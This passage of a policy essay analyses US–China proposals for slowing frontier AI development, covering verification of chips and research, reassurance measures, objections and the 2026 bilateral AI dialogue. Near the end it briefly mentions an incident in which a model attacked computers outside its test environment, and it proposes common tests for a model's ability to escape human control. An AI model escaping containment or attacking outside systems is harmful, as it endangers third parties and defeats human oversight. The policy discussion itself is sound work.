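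This is the main reason the draft bans research, and the ban has drawn some of the strongest criticism of Plan A. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that governments should restrict publication because openly shared ideas drove most past progress in AI. A reply warned that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points are reasonable. Publication makes secret research less valuable to its owner, but it also gives a dangerous idea to everyone at once, including people with unmonitored chips.

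Chips that are running one model may also be helping to train the next. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is a model's repeated attempts at a task, which can look like ordinary use. A developer could have another firm generate these attempts and send back the best ones. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Checking compliance would require access to company records as well as chips.

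The governments themselves might cheat. Another commenter asked what would keep the deal stable if the United States and China both learned of a method for building superintelligence that was efficient enough to use in secret. Each could then build it without the other noticing, so the agreement would hold only if each government feared superintelligence too much to build it.

Verification also can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and starts training openly. Scher and colleagues rely on escalating responses, from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project. These would have to work quickly, because the country would already have its chips. If the world's AI chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, a country would need perhaps a decade to rebuild, but everyone would also lose the AI they already use. The draft keeps the chips despite the shorter warning time.

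### How a leader can reassure others

A rival may fear what the leader will do with its existing AI systems, even if inspectors confirm that the leader has stopped building better ones. *Demonstrating Restraint*, published in February 2026, discusses how a leader can show that it won't use its lead against others. It covers diplomacy, limits built into AI systems and hardware, and institutional rules.

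Reassurance can make a slowdown more likely even if nobody's chances of technical success change. In the stag hunt based on Carlsmith's figures, a country that valued a world led by its rival at 0.4 needed to be 57% sure that the rival would slow down before it would do so itself. If the rival convinced it that such a world would be worth 0.7, the threshold would fall to 46%. If the country were only half convinced and valued that world at 0.55, the threshold would be 52%.

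Diplomacy is the easiest place to start. A leading state can say which uses of AI it rules out, offer other countries a share of the benefits, and warn them before a major test. A government that planned to dominate its rivals could say the same things, so these promises need to be backed by actions that require more sacrifice.

Technical limits can help support these agreements. A leading state might train its military AI to refuse to attack another country's nuclear forces, or fit its chips with locks that open only with a second government's consent. Institutional rules could require the legislature to approve certain uses, or give foreign inspectors a permanent office in the state's data centres.

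Such a limit is most convincing if it would hinder a state seeking dominance more than an honest leading state, if outsiders can check it, and if removing it takes longer than rivals need to respond. Suppose China would need six months to protect its missiles against a new American system. An AI model's rules would not reassure China much if American engineers could retrain the model in two weeks, even if inspectors had confirmed the rules the day before. A hardware lock that took a year to remove, in full view of inspectors, would leave China six months to spare.

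States can lawfully withdraw from treaties. The United States left the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. A treaty on AI would therefore need a notice period at least as long as the other side would need to respond.

Stronger reassurance carries risks for the leader. Inspectors who learn how a military system works may also learn how to copy or defeat it, and a limit that nobody can remove may preserve a mistake. A lock on chips that opens only when both governments agree avoids some of the danger of a permanent limit, while still preventing either government from acting alone.

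### Objections to international restraint

Carlsmith's essay also raises several objections to restraint between states, including that it can concentrate power. To enforce a halt, governments would have to monitor data centres, training runs and researchers, and a two-member council could use the same powers to keep every other country behind. Scher and colleagues accept that some of these measures could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

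That reply is strongest if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the surveillance would impose an immediate burden to avoid a distant danger. Narrow legal powers, public reporting and joint control by several states would reduce that burden. Scher and colleagues would let more states join the council over time, but they want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. Middle powers should ask for seats before they hand over information about their chips.

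Restraint can also *give ground to authoritarian states*. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement would give up America's technological lead and that inspections could leak secrets. American users would keep their existing models, but Chinese developers could train new ones up to the same limit as everyone else. Pacing gives up less of the lead, since the leader can stay ahead while both sides slow down. The loss is also smaller if China could steal or copy the models anyway.

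A third danger is *backlash*. A halt that prevented a catastrophe would look much like an unnecessary one. Investors and workers would see their losses but not the benefit, and voters might reject the next warning. Both groups of researchers have a partial answer. Scher and colleagues describe a staged approach that begins with openness and confidence-building. The AI Futures Project suggests trying a rule that reserves 5% to 20% of computing power for published safety research. A trial of that size would cost little enough to continue despite some public disappointment, and it would give officials practice before they needed to do more.

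The hardest objection to answer is that unused capability can build up. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 to build better AI. An agreement then limits this work to 5% of the country's computing power, but the country keeps buying chips. After three years it has 800 units and uses 40 to build better AI. If the agreement collapsed and the country went back to using 60%, it would immediately have 480 units for this work, 12 times as many as the day before. Progress could then be much faster than if there had been no agreement.

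The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder". Its Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction* to stop a country from abandoning the deal and keeping its chips for a race. This would remove much of the reward for leaving, but each side would have to trust that the mechanism worked and that nobody would trigger it by mistake.

Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and expected this to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. Less hardware would accumulate, but algorithmic improvements would still build up, and governments would find those harder to count. Any long agreement therefore needs a plan for what happens if it fails. For example, after a country gave notice, the permitted share could rise gradually over two years instead of returning to its old level at once.

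### Should democracies widen their lead first?

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China recommends that the United States and its allies first secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly through tighter chip controls. A large lead would give them time for safety work even if China refused every agreement, and would protect them if China signed one and cheated. If leads compound, waiting could also make a lost lead harder to regain.

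The US government's position is similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, The Straits Times reported.

But widening a lead takes time. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and tighter controls slow Chinese progress by a quarter. The lead would grow by three months a year, reaching 12 months after two years and 24 months after six. AI might be able to replace software engineers before then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

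An American lead long enough to allow a careful slowdown may also be long enough to frighten China, which might respond by stealing more, hurrying its own projects or preparing to sabotage American ones. If the United States wants a longer lead so that it can be careful, it has to make that purpose believable while the lead is growing.

Chip controls can still support an agreement. They leave fewer chips in China for inspectors to find, and the United States could offer to relax them in return for inspections. That offer will be worth less as China builds its own chips. The United States therefore has good reason to negotiate while it keeps its controls, and it should not make a 24-month lead a condition for starting talks. Amodei's September proposals are compatible with this, since they include coordination with authoritarian governments.

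### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired this first round.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the statements the two governments issued after the visit to announce the dialogue and the incident channel. The statements are nearly identical, except that the US calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about systems far beyond human ability.

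On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

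VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the understanding that people must stay involved in major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An officer who approves all of a machine's recommendations within seconds would technically be involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

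The next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The two governments were preparing for it through their trade consultations. This arrangement gives the talks experienced negotiators and regular meetings but also exposes them to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

| Step in the designs | What the two governments have announced |
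|---|---|
| Regular contact and confidence-building | The dialogue and the incident channel |
| Common tests of AI models | An expected exchange of testing methods, but no common test |
| Reassurance about how each side will use AI | A spoken understanding on military action |
| Limits on training, research or computing power | None |
| Joint tracking of chips | None; Washington restricts China's access on its own |
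| Inspectors or shared auditors | None |
| Penalties, a duration and conditions for ending | None |

The dialogue therefore resembles the first stage of Scher and colleagues' staged approach, but not yet Plan A, where both governments accept limits on their developers. Washington has not adopted domestic pacing either, though Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Mint also reported that the department run by Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, helped write the new limits on China's access to chips.

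A useful next step would be to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The governments could promise to warn each other within 24 hours whenever a model attacks computers outside its test environment, as happened in the Hugging Face attack. In the Chinese publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that they next address what developers must do before releasing a system. If both countries required the same test for the ability to escape human control, each could ask to see the other's results. Disputes over those results would show how much access inspectors would need for a larger agreement.
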